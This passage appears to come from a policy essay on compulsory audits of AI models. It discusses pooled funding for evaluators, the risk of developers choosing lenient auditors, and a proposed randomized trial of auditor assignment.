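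Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares the present arrangement to the bond-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators, an idea the AI company Anthropic has also endorsed. The pool would resemble the central fund in Gujarat, but on its own it would leave out random assignment and back-checks. A developer that could still choose its evaluator could pick a lenient one.

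On this evidence, compulsory audits make sense for products that can do serious harm, provided that auditors can measure the claim, the developer doesn't choose the auditor, and a regulator acts on failures. Without those conditions, the result is more likely to resemble New York's. A regulator that isn't sure could run a trial. For the first two years, it could randomly assign auditors to half the developers and let the other half choose their own, then have a separate team retest a sample of models from both groups.
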